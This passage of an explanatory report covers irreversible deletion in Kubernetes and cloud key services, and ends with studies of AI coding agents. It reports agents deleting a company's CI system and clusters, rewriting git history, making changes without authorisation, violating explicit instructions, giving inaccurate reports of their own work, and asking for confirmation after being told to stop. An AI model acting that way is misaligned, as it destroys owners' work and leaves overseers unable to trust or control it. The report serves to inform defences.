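A recovery window applies only to particular ways of deleting data. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a private cloud belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. The private cloud was a set of servers reserved for UniSuper, and it ran hundreds of virtual machines.

Google's staff set up one of UniSuper's private clouds in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one field blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system then assigned a one-year term, with automatic deletion at the end. Google normally notifies a customer before a deletion the customer has requested, but UniSuper received no warning because nobody had requested this one.

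UniSuper had duplicated its systems, but the deletion removed both copies. In a joint statement published by UniSuper (2024), the copies were said to be in two geographies. Google later said they were in two zones of a single region, and that the incident affected only one of the fund's several private clouds.

Recovery took several days of round-the-clock work. UniSuper credited backups held with another provider, while Google also credited backups in its own object storage, which the deletion had not touched. Both sets were stored outside the private cloud they protected. Google says that nothing like this had happened before and that it has retired the tool and corrected the fault. The case involved no agent, but an expiry date can delete the work of an agent or its owner just as quietly.

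## What deleting a Kubernetes namespace removes

Many companies order disks and load balancers from a cloud provider through Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs on a group of servers, called a cluster, and requests the storage and network equipment those programs need. Users describe what they want in short text records called objects. One object may specify three copies of a web server, and another may hold a password. Kubernetes keeps these objects in a database called etcd and continually adjusts the cluster to match them. Each program runs in a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops.

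A namespace is a container for objects. Kubernetes' *Share a Cluster with Namespaces* describes a company that gives development and production separate namespaces, so that developers can work freely without affecting production. A user deletes a namespace with kubectl, the standard command-line tool, by typing `kubectl delete namespaces` and the namespace's name. The page warns that this deletes everything in the namespace. Unlike Terraform, kubectl shows no plan first and by default doesn't ask for confirmation, so a person or an agent can delete hundreds of objects without seeing a list of them.

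### How Kubernetes empties a namespace

The delete request changes the namespace's status from Active to Terminating, and Kubernetes then refuses new objects in it. A background program, the namespace controller, goes through each type of object and deletes those it finds in the namespace. According to a copy of Kubernetes' design document on CNCFStack, the ban on new objects stops other programs from adding to a type that the controller has already cleared.

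Kubernetes used to delete a namespace's contents in a partly random order, so it could remove a pod's firewall rules while the pod was still running. *KEP-5080* (Kubernetes, 2024), a design proposal, fixed this. Kubernetes now deletes the pods, waits for them to stop, and then deletes everything else in no fixed order. This became a stable feature in version 1.34, released in August 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025).

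A finalizer is a marker on an object that stops Kubernetes from removing it until a clean-up step has finished. For example, an object with a finalizer might represent an AWS load balancer. When somebody deletes the object, Kubernetes records the time but leaves the object in place. A controller then deletes the actual load balancer and removes the finalizer. Once no finalizers remain, Kubernetes removes the object.

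Kubernetes has no built-in way to cancel or undo the deletion of a namespace in the Terminating state, even though some of the objects still exist, as they would after a soft delete. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* states that a user cannot bring an object back after requesting its deletion and can only create a similar one. The owner can at best save copies of what is left. If a pod is slow to stop, the passwords in the namespace may still be there to export.

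A deletion can also get stuck, for example if the controller that should handle a finalizer is no longer running. Red Hat's *The hidden dangers of terminating namespaces* shows a namespace that is still Terminating even though the command has reported it deleted. A Google Cloud troubleshooting guide includes steps for emptying the namespace's list of finalizers by hand. Kubernetes then removes the namespace, but the clean-up the finalizers were waiting for may never happen. The Kubernetes documentation advises against removing finalizers unless the user knows what they were for and has done that work another way. An agent told to delete a stuck namespace could easily find the manual steps, follow them, and leave behind a running load balancer that the company still pays for.

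### From the claim to the disk

A pod's own files normally disappear with it, so a database needs a separate disk, which it gets through a persistent volume claim. The claim is an object in the namespace that requests a certain amount of storage. Kubernetes usually then creates a disk at the cloud provider and a persistent volume, which is the cluster's record of that disk. Deleting the namespace deletes the claim. The volume belongs to the cluster, not the namespace, and its reclaim policy determines what happens to it and the disk.

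A volume's reclaim policy is normally either Delete or Retain. According to Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume*, Delete is the default for volumes that Kubernetes creates automatically, but this may not suit "precious data".

Suppose a shop runs its order database in a pod called `orders-db`, in a namespace called `shop`. The pod has a claim, `orders-data`, for 100 GB of storage, and Kubernetes created an AWS disk for that claim. An agent then deletes the namespace.

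| | Policy is Delete | Policy is Retain |
|---|---|---|
| Pod | stops and disappears | stops and disappears |
| Claim | disappears once the pod has gone | disappears once the pod has gone |
| AWS disk | Kubernetes has AWS delete it | remains, with all the orders |
| Volume record | disappears after the disk | remains, marked "Released" |

With Delete, the orders now exist only in snapshots or other copies, unless the owner had set up a recovery window for AWS disks beforehand. With Retain, the shop has lost no orders, but it still has some manual work to do. The volume refers to the old claim, and Kubernetes won't give it to a new claim, even one with the same name. An administrator can reconnect it in four steps:

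1. Create the `shop` namespace again.
2. Edit the volume's `claimRef` field, which still identifies the old claim, so that it reserves the volume for a new `orders-data` claim.
3. Create that claim with the volume's name in its `volumeName` field, the same storage class, and a size of no more than 100 GB.
4. Start the database pod with the new claim.

Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* explains both fields. Simply clearing `claimRef` also frees the volume, but another claim could then take it first.

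The same page gives three steps for reclaiming a retained volume: deleting the volume's record, cleaning up the data and deleting the disk. They are meant for somebody who has finished with the data, but an agent looking up what to do with a "Released" volume could follow all three and destroy the orders.

When Kubernetes creates a volume, it copies the policy from the volume's storage class, which is a template for new disks. Changing the storage class later doesn't affect existing volumes, so an owner has to switch those to Retain individually. `kubectl get pv` lists every volume with its policy, and a second command changes the policy. The change should still work after a deletion has begun, as long as the claim still exists, so someone who notices while the database is shutting down might be able to save the disk.

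Delete is the default policy partly because unused disks still cost money. Until recently, deleting a volume's record before its claim left the provider's disk in place despite a Delete policy. Kubernetes (2025) described such disks as leaks and announced a fix, which has been stable since version 1.33. The fix makes sense for a team that often creates test disks, but without it, an owner whose agent deleted the record first could have kept the disk.

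Catalyst Cloud's *Persistent volume retention* says that the New Zealand provider instead makes Retain the default to prevent accidental removal, and that customers can attach a retained disk to another cluster. This is close to what Abdelwahab wants from platforms, except that the customer has to delete unwanted disks. The policy applies only when somebody removes a claim, and on Catalyst Cloud it has no effect on the disks if somebody deletes the whole cluster first.

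### Passwords and load balancers

A retained disk may be of little use at first if the shop has lost the database password. Kubernetes stores passwords and tokens in objects called Secrets, which it deletes with the rest of the namespace. Teams sensibly avoid putting readable passwords in their code, so the Secret in the cluster is sometimes the only copy anyone can find quickly.

HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes such a loss first-hand. While waiting for take-off, the author gave Claude Code kubectl access to the company's production cluster. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the agent had deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code. The author spent half the flight rebuilding it and asked colleagues to send the secrets over WhatsApp, because the satellite connection was too slow to load web pages.

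The account doesn't include the command, so it isn't clear whether the agent deleted a whole namespace or individual objects. It also omits what happened to the system's disk. The company sells the agent product that the post recommends. The author argues that kubectl access has "no granularity", because one credential can both resize a volume and delete a namespace. That was true of the agent's credential, but Kubernetes can grant permission to change objects without permission to delete them.

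A second first-hand report has even less detail. *The Day Claude Code Deleted My Cluster* (2026), the abstract of a devopsdays Portland talk, says that Claude Code wrecked one cluster after its user gave it full access to a deployment pipeline, and deleted 250 clusters in a later incident. The abstract does not explain how this happened or what the company recovered.

Deleting an object can also remove things outside the cluster. If a controller created a load balancer for the shop's website, the controller normally deletes it when the object is deleted. Recreating the object produces a new load balancer, usually with a different address, and the website stays unreachable until its domain name points to that address.

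The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) describes how a script for deleting a test cluster ran against the live one because kubectl's context, the setting that selects a cluster, was wrong. The script removed the component that routed web traffic, along with monitoring, logging and several other components. The team noticed at 18:27 and recorded the repair at 19:05, but one group of services was still down because its domain names pointed to the old load balancer. The cluster couldn't update those names automatically because a record of who owned them was also wrong. The team didn't resolve the whole incident until 21:41, more than three hours after it began.

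### Deleting a definition or a file

Kubernetes lets users add new types of object by writing a custom resource definition. A database company, for example, could define a type called `Database`, and its controller would create pods and claims for every object of that type. According to the Kubernetes documentation, deleting a definition also deletes all the objects that use it. If somebody later recreates the definition, there will be no objects of that type at first.

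Deleting a custom resource definition can remove more than deleting a namespace, because the definition applies to the whole cluster. Suppose ten teams each have a `Database` object in their own namespace. A single command to delete the `Database` definition would delete all ten objects, and the controller might then remove the pods and claims behind them. If it did, the default reclaim policy would cause the disks to be deleted too.

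An engineer can accidentally delete a definition by uninstalling the software it came with. According to Operator Framework's *Deleting an extension*, deleting a single object uninstalls an extension together with its definitions. ngrok, which connects programs to the internet, packages its definitions with its controller by default, so uninstalling the controller also starts the deletion of every ngrok object. The controller's finalizers can also delete the matching resources in ngrok's own service, although the default `drainPolicy` setting, Retain, presumably prevents this. An agent that reinstalls such software to fix an error could therefore delete much more than the software itself.

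Deployment tools can cause the same losses when somebody deletes or moves a text file. Argo CD and Flux keep a cluster in line with files in a git repository. With pruning turned on, they also delete any object they manage if they no longer find its file, which can happen when an engineer moves a folder. If a missing file describes a namespace, Kubernetes deletes everything in that namespace, including objects the tool never managed. Argo CD prunes automatically only if the owner turns that on, while Flux requires the owner to choose whether to prune.

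After its incident, HelixML stopped letting its agent run kubectl. The agent now proposes changes in git, a person approves them, and Flux applies them. The first real test was a one-line proposal to enlarge a nearly full disk from 8 to 20 GB, which worked without downtime. This arrangement is much safer than direct access, but pruning weakens it. If Flux prunes, an approved change that removes the wrong file also deletes the objects defined in it, and the reviewer sees only the missing file, not the disks that could be lost. HelixML writes that changes in git are "revertable", but reverting this one would bring back the objects without the contents of a deleted disk.

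### Ways to recover a namespace

An owner can recreate the objects from files, restore the cluster's database, or use a backup tool.

| Method | What comes back | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Files in version control | the objects described in the files | secrets kept elsewhere, objects made by hand, data on disks |
| etcd snapshot | every object in the cluster, including secrets | data on disks, and all changes since the snapshot |
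| Velero backup | the objects in a chosen namespace, and its disks if the backup covers them | changes since the backup, and most resources outside the cluster |

Reapplying the files is the quickest method if the team has kept them up to date. The Ministry of Justice used its deployment pipeline to restore certificates and monitoring rules this way. However, this method won't restore changes that an engineer or an agent with kubectl access made directly in the cluster without updating the files.

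An etcd snapshot is more complete because etcd holds every object, but it is a poor way to recover one namespace. Kubernetes's instructions for restoring it require administrators to stop every API server in the cluster, restore all copies of etcd and then restart the servers. This also returns every other namespace to its earlier state, so a team that deployed new software after the snapshot would lose the change. Many owners don't have this option because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run etcd for customers of their managed Kubernetes services and give them no direct access to it, according to *Kubernetes etcd*, a guide for people who run their own clusters.

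The snapshot doesn't contain the shop's orders either. Ubuntu's *Backups* notes that Kubernetes itself has no way to back up the data in persistent volumes. If the policy was Delete, restoring etcd brings back a volume record for an AWS disk that no longer exists.

Velero, an open-source backup tool, fits this kind of loss better. It copies Kubernetes objects to object storage, takes disk snapshots through the cloud provider, and can back up or restore a single namespace. One restore could return the shop's password, claim and orders as they were at the last backup. Velero can also copy the files from volumes attached to pods, which helps when the provider's disks don't support snapshots. Velero's *File System Backup* has described that method as beta quality, so an owner should test a restore before relying on it.

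Velero's backup schedules are objects in the cluster. If an agent deletes Velero's namespace while tidying up, the existing backups remain in object storage, but Velero stops making new ones. The owner may not notice until a restore returns order data that is weeks out of date.

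## Why destroying an encryption key can make intact backups useless

A Velero backup can outlast the cluster it came from, and a final snapshot on AWS outlasts its database. Either copy may be encrypted with a customer-managed key, which is a key in the provider's key service that the customer controls and can destroy. Once that key is destroyed, nobody can read the copy. An agent told to delete unused keys could therefore make years of backups unreadable without deleting any of them.

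Customers who never chose their own key are mostly safe from losing backups this way. AWS encrypts disks with a key it manages unless the customer picks another, and it doesn't let customers delete the keys it manages. Customers who take extra precautions may be more exposed, because some safeguards need a customer-managed key. For example, according to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot errors when I copy encrypted Amazon EBS snapshots*, a customer cannot share a snapshot with a second account if it is encrypted with the default key.

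### How two keys protect one file

Two formulas show what envelope encryption leaves in storage, with *d* for the data key and *k* for the customer-managed key that encrypts it:

C = E_d(data)

W = E_k(d)

E_d means encryption with the data key *d*. C is the encrypted data, and W is *d* encrypted with another key, *k*. Reading C requires *d*, and recovering *d* from W requires *k*. AWS disks work this way, with C stored on the disk and W in the disk's metadata.

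Suppose a company encrypts a backup file like this and keeps five copies, including one with another provider and one in an office safe. Each copy contains the same C and W. If somebody destroys *k*, nobody can recover *d* from W, and without *d* nobody can read C in any of the copies, even the one in the safe. Guessing *d* is hopeless because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values.

Only a second way to recover the data, one that didn't depend on *k*, would have helped. More copies of C and W don't provide that, however far apart the company keeps them.

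Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025) reported an extortion campaign, known as Codefinger, that left companies' files in S3 but made them unreadable, with no known way to recover them except by paying for the keys. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), a government alert about such a campaign, said victims who had turned on versioning could restore their data.

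### Copies that stay readable

A copy encrypted under a different key survives the loss of *k*. If a customer creates a disk from a snapshot and picks a second key, *k2*, AWS generates a new data key for the disk and encrypts it with *k2*, according to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*. The new disk doesn't depend on *k*, but AWS needs *k* to read the snapshot, so the customer has to make the copy while *k* still works.

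A multi-Region key also helps. It is a set of AWS keys in different regions that share the same key material, the secret number used to encrypt data, so each key can decrypt what another has encrypted. If an agent deletes one replica, the others still work, and the owner can recreate the missing one from the primary key. The primary key's own waiting period begins only after all its replicas have been deleted. With seven-day waits, deleting the whole set takes at least 14 days. The owner has to make the key multi-Region when creating it, because AWS cannot convert an existing key.

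Some companies keep their keys outside the cloud, in their own key manager, and link them to the provider's key service. Having the original key may not be enough to recover their data if the linked key is deleted. On AWS, deleting the linked key leaves the external key untouched, but AWS doesn't list this arrangement among its exceptions to permanent loss. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* states explicitly that once Google has destroyed its side of the link, nobody can decrypt the data that used it, even if the external key still exists. For one type of linked key, Google also sends the external manager a request to destroy the original.

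When customers import a key, they generate the key material themselves, upload a copy and can keep the original. On Google Cloud, uploading the same material again restores a destroyed key. On AWS, this works if the imported material was deleted or expired but the key itself still exists. If a symmetric key itself is deleted, the original material can't recover the data it encrypted.

### Why AWS cannot rebuild a deleted key

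AWS services protect stored data with symmetric keys, which use the same secret to encrypt and decrypt. A customer who still has the secret cannot use it to decrypt the data, because AWS binds each ciphertext, or piece of encrypted data, to information unique to the key that made it.

The second formula above therefore omits *m*, the information about the key. A fuller version is W = E_k(d, m). When AWS decrypts W, it checks that *m* belongs to the key in use. If the customer creates a new key from the same material, the secret is identical but the new key has different information, *m'*, so the check fails and AWS doesn't return *d*.

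AWS calls this a security feature, because it guarantees that only the key that encrypted a ciphertext can decrypt it, but it hurts anyone who deletes a key by mistake. Asymmetric keys, which come in public and private pairs, don't have this restriction on AWS because their ciphertexts use a standard format. A customer who kept the original key material can recreate an asymmetric key or use the material outside AWS. But AWS services don't encrypt disks or databases with asymmetric keys, so this exception rarely saves a backup.

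### How long each provider waits

All three large providers normally wait before destroying a key, and a customer can reverse the deletion during that time.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default wait | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Possible range | 7 to 30 days | 1 to 120 days | 7 to 90 days |
| When the length is set | at deletion | when creating the key | when creating the vault |
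| Can a customer end it early? | no | no known way | yes, by purging, unless purge protection is on |

On AWS, the person or program that requests a key's deletion also chooses the waiting period. An owner who relies on the 30-day default may get only seven days if an agent requests the minimum. The actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer than requested, but an owner shouldn't plan on the extra day. To rescue the key, somebody has to cancel the deletion and make sure the key is enabled again.

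Google fixes the waiting period before destruction when the customer creates the key, so an agent that deletes the key later cannot shorten it. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, the minimum is 24 hours, except that keys reserved for imported material can have no wait. A restored key stays disabled until the customer enables it. Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* explains that an organisation can also set a minimum wait for its new keys and require users to disable a key before destroying it.

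Google's pages give different defaults for the wait before a key is destroyed. Google Cloud's *gcloud kms keys versions destroy*, the reference for the command that destroys a key, gives 24 hours. The two pages that explain the process in detail give 30 days, so that is probably the current default. An older key could still have a short wait, because customers cannot change the setting after creating the key. Owners can look up the wait for each key, and should do so before an emergency.

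After the wait, Google may take up to 45 days to remove the key material from all its systems, including backups. Google states that the customer cannot recover the material during this period, whereas a hidden snapshot saved Grigorev's database. Google also warns that destroying a key sometimes leads to the permanent deletion of the encrypted resources themselves.

Azure has the longest default wait but allows it to end early. Unless purge protection is on, a user with a separate purge permission can permanently remove a deleted key immediately. Terraform's Azure plug-in may do this by default. Microsoft says most services that use Key Vault for encryption, including its storage service, require purge protection. But Key Vault itself leaves it off by default, so a company that encrypts files with its own software may not have it.

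Deleting an Azure vault also deletes its role assignments, which specify who may use it, and restoring the vault doesn't bring them back. A disk or application that relied on one of these assignments may still be unable to reach its key until an administrator recreates the assignment. An owner could easily mistake this for a failed recovery.

### A disk that keeps working after its key is gone

A waiting period is useful only if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. On AWS, a key stops working as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, but only some of the things that depend on it fail that day. Downloading an encrypted file from S3 fails because S3 has to request the file's data key, and that request is refused. But a disk attached to a running server keeps working, because it doesn't need the customer-managed key again until the next time AWS attaches it.

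AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* follows one disk through the process:

1. The customer creates an encrypted disk. AWS generates a data key, encrypts it with the customer-managed key and stores the result with the disk.
2. The customer attaches the disk to a server. AWS decrypts the data key and places it in a hardware component beside the server.
3. Somebody makes the customer-managed key unusable. The hardware already has the data key, so the server keeps reading and writing as usual.
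4. The disk comes off the server, and AWS removes the data key from the hardware.
5. The customer tries to attach the disk again. AWS cannot decrypt the data key, so the attachment fails.

Weeks or months can pass between the third and fourth steps. AWS lets customers set an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion, and sends a notification when it cannot create or attach a disk because of its key. Neither helps while the disk stays attached, because nothing tries to use the key.

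Rebooting a server from its own operating system may not reveal that the encryption key has been destroyed, because the server normally stays on the same hardware, with the data key still in place. Stopping the server in the AWS console and starting it again usually moves it to other hardware, where AWS has to decrypt the data key again.

Azure's disks fail much sooner. Microsoft says that when somebody disables or deletes a customer-managed key, any virtual machine whose disks use the key shuts down automatically, and reads and writes generally start to fail after an hour. This causes an outage that AWS would have avoided. But I think this is better if the deletion was accidental, because the owner finds out the same day and by default has about 90 days left to restore the key.

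The gap can be even longer for data encrypted outside the cloud with a public key. Anyone who has downloaded the public key from an AWS key pair can keep encrypting files after somebody deletes the private key. They get no error message, and nobody can open the files unless the owner kept the original private key.

### A restart on day 40

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders on an encrypted AWS disk attached to one server. An agent asked to cut costs schedules the disk's key for deletion and chooses the minimum waiting period of seven days. On day 40, an engineer stops the server to make it larger, then restarts it.

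| Day | The server | The key | Can the shop save its orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes orders | awaiting deletion | yes, by cancelling the deletion |
| 1 to 6 | takes orders | awaiting deletion | yes, by cancelling the deletion |
| 7 or 8 | takes orders | AWS deletes it | yes, by copying them from the running server |
| 9 to 39 | takes orders | gone | yes, by copying them from the running server |
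| 40 | cannot start with the disk | gone | no |

By day 40 the shop has lost every order on the disk, not just those from the past 40 days. A 30-day wait would not have changed the result, because AWS would still have deleted the key ten days before the restart.

The shop can't recover its data from the disk's snapshots. AWS automatically encrypts a snapshot taken directly from an encrypted disk with the same key, so the snapshots from before day 0 are unreadable too. AWS says that creating or attaching a disk fails when its key is unusable, but doesn't mention taking a snapshot. If the nightly snapshots kept succeeding after day 0, the shop would have about 40 new ones by the day of the restart. It couldn't restore any of them, because AWS needs a snapshot's key to create a disk from it.

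Between days 8 and 39, an engineer can still save the orders because the server can read them. The engineer attaches a second disk encrypted with a working key and copies the files across. The server reads decrypted data, and AWS encrypts it again for the new disk. The server must keep running until the copy is complete and somebody has checked it. Someone who has just discovered the missing key might restart the server to try to fix the problem, but this would make the orders unreadable.

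On its troubleshooting page, AWS says that customers whose snapshot has lost its key must take a new snapshot from the source disk and specify a new key. That can work if the disk uses a different key from the deleted one. If the disk also depends on the deleted key, a new snapshot would have the same problem, so copying the files is safer.

A restart can give a warning in time only if it happens during the waiting period. Suppose the shop stops and starts its server every 60 days, and the agent schedules the deletion on a random day. The chance that a restart falls within a seven-day wait is 7/60, or about 12%. With a 30-day wait, it is 30/60, or 50%. For a wait of *w* days and a restart every *R* days, the chance is w/R, up to a maximum of 1. If the server restarts only once a year, the chance is about 8% even with the 30-day default.

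### Keys that look unused

Agents and engineers delete keys mainly because the keys look unused. Until this year, checking whether an AWS key was still in use meant searching its activity logs. AWS keeps those logs for 90 days, so customers can look further back only if they saved them.

On 23 April 2026 AWS began recording the last successful use of each key in most of its regions, and it announced the feature four days later (AWS, 2026). Customers can look up the date and type of the last operation, although the record may lag by up to an hour. The web console also shows this date to anyone about to schedule a key's deletion. A program that schedules a deletion through the API has to retrieve the date separately.

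Someone may have used a key even if its usage record is empty. AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage* explains that this can happen when the customer created the key before tracking began. On 7 October 2026, the record went back only 167 days. A company that last opened its tax archive in March would find no recorded use of the archive's key, even though it will need the key next spring.

The record also misses ongoing use of an attached disk. AWS logs a use when it decrypts the disk's data key, not when the server reads or writes. The key for a production database that has run continuously since March therefore looks the same as the key for an abandoned test. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* tells customers not to rely on the date alone for such keys, and AWS's blog post about the feature says they must first check for disks and snapshots that depend on the key.

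That blog post includes a short script that lists keys nobody has used for a chosen number of days. The script also lists every key with no recorded use, whatever the limit. Tracking began on 23 April, so a run on 1 May with a limit of 180 days would have listed the key of any disk that had stayed attached since before tracking began, even though there were only eight days of records. The script marks such keys with an asterisk and a note, but an agent that reads only the list of names could schedule all of them for deletion.

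AWS also lets owners use the record to block requests to disable or delete a key. A key's policy, the set of rules on who may use the key and how, can now include a condition called `kms:TrailingDaysWithoutKeyUsage`. In AWS's example, the policy blocks these requests for any key used in the past 365 days. The rule applies to everyone, including an agent with an otherwise valid credential, but an agent that can edit the policy could remove it.

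This safeguard is useful for a key that programs use every day, but weaker for the shop's disk, because the key's last recorded use is the day AWS attached the disk. With a 365-day limit, the policy would stop protecting a server's disk after a year without a restart. An owner could set a much longer limit, or forbid deletion of any key that protects production data, no matter when it was last used.

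AWS and Google recommend disabling a key before deleting it and watching the logs for failed attempts to use it. The owner can re-enable a disabled key at any time. Google suggests matching the test to how people use the data. If a process runs every quarter, for example, the key should stay disabled until that process has completed successfully. But this test can miss an attached AWS disk that depends on the key, because the disk keeps working at first whether the key is disabled or deleted. To reveal the problem, the owner would have to stop and start the server, or restore a snapshot, during the test.

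Google can also show which resources a key protects, which is a better starting point than the date of last use, but it says that none of its checks can guarantee that nobody will need the key again. AWS says that its key service doesn't store or count the ciphertexts made with a key, so the owner has to search each service.

Key rotation can also lead to the loss of backups. Rotating a key means generating new key material for future encryption. On Google Cloud, this adds a new version of the key, but older data still needs the old version. If a company rotates its backup key on 1 January, its December backups depend on version 1 and later ones use version 2. If an agent then destroys version 1 because it is out of date, the December backups can no longer be restored, although every new backup still can. AWS avoids this by keeping all the key material it has generated until somebody deletes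 the whole key.

When it is unclear whether a key is still needed, leaving it disabled is usually more sensible than deleting it. AWS charges about a dollar a month for a key, so even a hundred unnecessary keys cost much less than one lost database. Deletion makes more sense when the owner wants the data to become unreadable, for example to honour an erasure request.

### When code deletes the key

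Infrastructure-as-code can delete a key as part of a larger change, even if no one runs a command that mentions encryption. Pulumi's *CryptoKey* (2026) documents the resource for keys on Google Cloud. Destroying that resource removes the key from the state file and deletes all the key's versions. The page warns that data encrypted with the key "will be irrecoverable".

That warning eventually becomes true, but it is misleading at first because Google only schedules the key versions for destruction. The same page gives the default wait as 30 days, during which the data is unreadable but not lost. Someone who reads the warning just after running `terraform destroy` by mistake might give up with almost a month left to restore the key.

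The owner has to make that repair outside Terraform, because the state file no longer lists the key. This means restoring each key version through Google's console or command line and then enabling it. Running the old code again would probably fail, because it would try to create a key whose name still exists in the Google project. Once the versions are enabled, an engineer can add the key back to the state file.

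The resource's deletion policy can prevent this problem, but it defaults to DELETE. PREVENT makes a destroy fail, while ABANDON removes the key from the state file but leaves the key working. ABANDON suits a team that regularly tears down an environment but wants its old backups to remain readable. As with the snapshot settings on AWS, Terraform uses the value in the state file, so a change to the policy offers no protection until somebody applies it.

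Trying to make a key safer by lengthening its waiting period before destruction could also destroy it. Google fixes this period when the key is created, so changing it from one day to 30 in the code may force Terraform to replace the key. Terraform would then schedule the old key's versions for destruction after the original one-day wait. The Terraform plan should show the replacement, and an engineer who sees it there should not apply the plan.

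AWS has removed a similar risk in CloudFormation. An older AWS introduction to creating keys with the tool says that changing certain settings, such as a key's type, schedules the existing key for deletion and creates a new one. AWS's current reference says that the update now fails, whatever replacement policy the customer has set, to protect against deleting a key by accident.

Removing a key from a CloudFormation template schedules its deletion, by default after 30 days. Adding the same lines back doesn't cancel the deletion. CloudFormation creates a new key, even if the template gives it the same name. An engineer who notices the mistake and reverts the change would see a successful update and a working key, but the old key would still be scheduled for deletion. New disks would use the new key, but nobody could restore snapshots encrypted with the old one, and the loss would become permanent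 when the waiting period ended. To save those snapshots, somebody has to cancel the deletion in the key service before then.

The same thing can happen to the final snapshot of a deleted database. Suppose a shop's Terraform configuration lists both its database and the customer-managed key that encrypts it. An agent runs `terraform destroy`, AWS takes a final snapshot as the settings require, and Terraform schedules the key for deletion in the same run. The owner has only until the key's waiting period ends to recover the data, but may see no hurry because the snapshot itself has no expiry date. A listing of snapshots might still show the copy as available the day after the key is gone.

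Keeping the key in a separate Terraform project would prevent this, since destroying the database's project would not delete the key. Grigorev's idea of keeping backups outside Terraform's control has to cover their encryption keys too.

### Backups in a second account

Companies often copy snapshots to a second AWS account so that an agent or intruder in the first cannot delete the copies. The owner shares the snapshot and gives the second account permission to use the key that encrypts it. Someone in the second account then copies the snapshot and chooses a key that belongs to that account. The finished copy no longer depends on the first account's key.

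If the company only shares the snapshot, the snapshot and its key both stay in the first account. The second account can see and restore the snapshot, so it may look like a working backup. An agent in the first account could still make it unreadable by scheduling the key's deletion. An administrator could do the same by closing the account, because AWS then makes its keys inaccessible. A copy in the second account has the same weakness if it is encrypted with the first account's key.

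An owner can check whether a backup uses the same key as the original by looking up the key identifier in the backup's details. If the identifiers match, deleting that key can make both copies unreadable. A different key gives little protection if the same agent has permission to destroy both keys, so the owner should also find out who can delete the backup's key.

Regular test restores would catch most of these mistakes while they can still be undone. Grigorev's nightly program builds a new database from the latest backup. If a customer-managed key protected that backup and somebody scheduled the key for deletion on a Friday afternoon, the restore would fail early on Saturday. Even with AWS's shortest waiting period, that would leave about six days to cancel the deletion, provided the program alerted somebody to the failure.

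## Whether AI agents recognise an irreversible command

An agent cannot tell from the text of a command alone whether its effect is permanent, because that depends on facts such as whether a bucket has versioning on or a disk still depends on an encryption key. If agents reliably checked these facts before every deletion and stopped when they found no way to undo it, owners could rely less on other safeguards. Researchers have looked for destructive behaviour in session logs, user complaints and staged tasks, but most of their evidence concerns code and local files, not cloud resources.

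### Objections in ordinary sessions

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. These come closest to a record of everyday use because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. A language model picked out the episodes in which developers objected, and a second pass rejected almost half of these as unsupported by the conversation.

The agent violated an explicit instruction in 38% of the remaining episodes, including 49% of those in command-line tools and 32% of those in code editors. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, while others made cloud infrastructure changes that put user data at risk.

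In about 90% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Most of the 11 that caused hard-to-reverse damage involved an agent exceeding its authorisation. For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's git history and deleted unsaved work. If the labels are right, the developer had already said where to stop in these cases, so recognising an irreversible command was not the main difficulty.

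Agents corrected themselves in only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution. But the study included an episode only if the developer objected, so the figure leaves out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained and deletions that nobody noticed during the session. The researchers worked from conversations, not from the state of any cloud account, and their categories don't separate cloud resources from other outside systems.

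There is some sign of improvement, as the number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the fall may reflect a shift towards command-line tools, where developers send more messages per session and object in fewer of them. Over the same period, violated instructions and agents' inaccurate reports of their own work made up a growing share of the episodes.

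### Complaints without a denominator

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 issues, or public problem reports, from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. The study filtered the issues for safety failures using the votes of three language models, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of the 789 that remained. Of the 547 confirmed failures, 134 (24.5%) involved destructive operations, defined as irreversible commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorisation.

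The reviewers rated about 60% of the incidents high or critical in severity. The share was 68.4% for setup and configuration, which probably includes most work with Terraform or Kubernetes, and 65.1% for bug fixing. More than half of the incidents in documentation and optimisation work were rated below high.

In the study, "irreversible" has a looser meaning than it does for a deleted database. In one incident with the top rating, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which git can restore if the developer has saved earlier versions there. In another, the agent destroyed nothing but chose an oversized Azure database for 35 megabytes of data, and the owner found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The study does not count deleted cloud resources separately.

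Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 141 incidents to what they call "security criticality blindness", in which the agent handled a password file or a login system as if it were any other text. This is close to failing to recognise an irreversible command. But public complaints rarely include a full record of what the agent did, so the researchers had to infer the cause from what users wrote.

Nobody can calculate from these complaints how often agents delete things, because there is no count of the sessions that went well. Suppose tool A attracts 100 reports of deletions in ten million sessions, and tool B attracts ten in 100,000. Tool B then has ten times as many reported deletions per session. Similarly, bug fixing may appear often in the complaints because developers often ask for it. Al Hasan and Biswas warn against treating their figures as the risk of each task.

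Most of the complaints on GitHub describe serious harm, whereas most of the objections in the session logs concern wasted time. People are more likely to file a complaint when the damage is serious, which probably explains much of this difference, although the two studies rate severity differently.

Complaints also miss failures. A company that loses a database may prefer not to announce it, and one that restores it within five minutes has little reason to. The best-known cases have the same bias. Grigorev and Crane both published long accounts of their failures, but an engineer whose agent checked the backups and declined to run `terraform destroy` would have had no incident to report.

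### Seventeen tasks on real Azure resources

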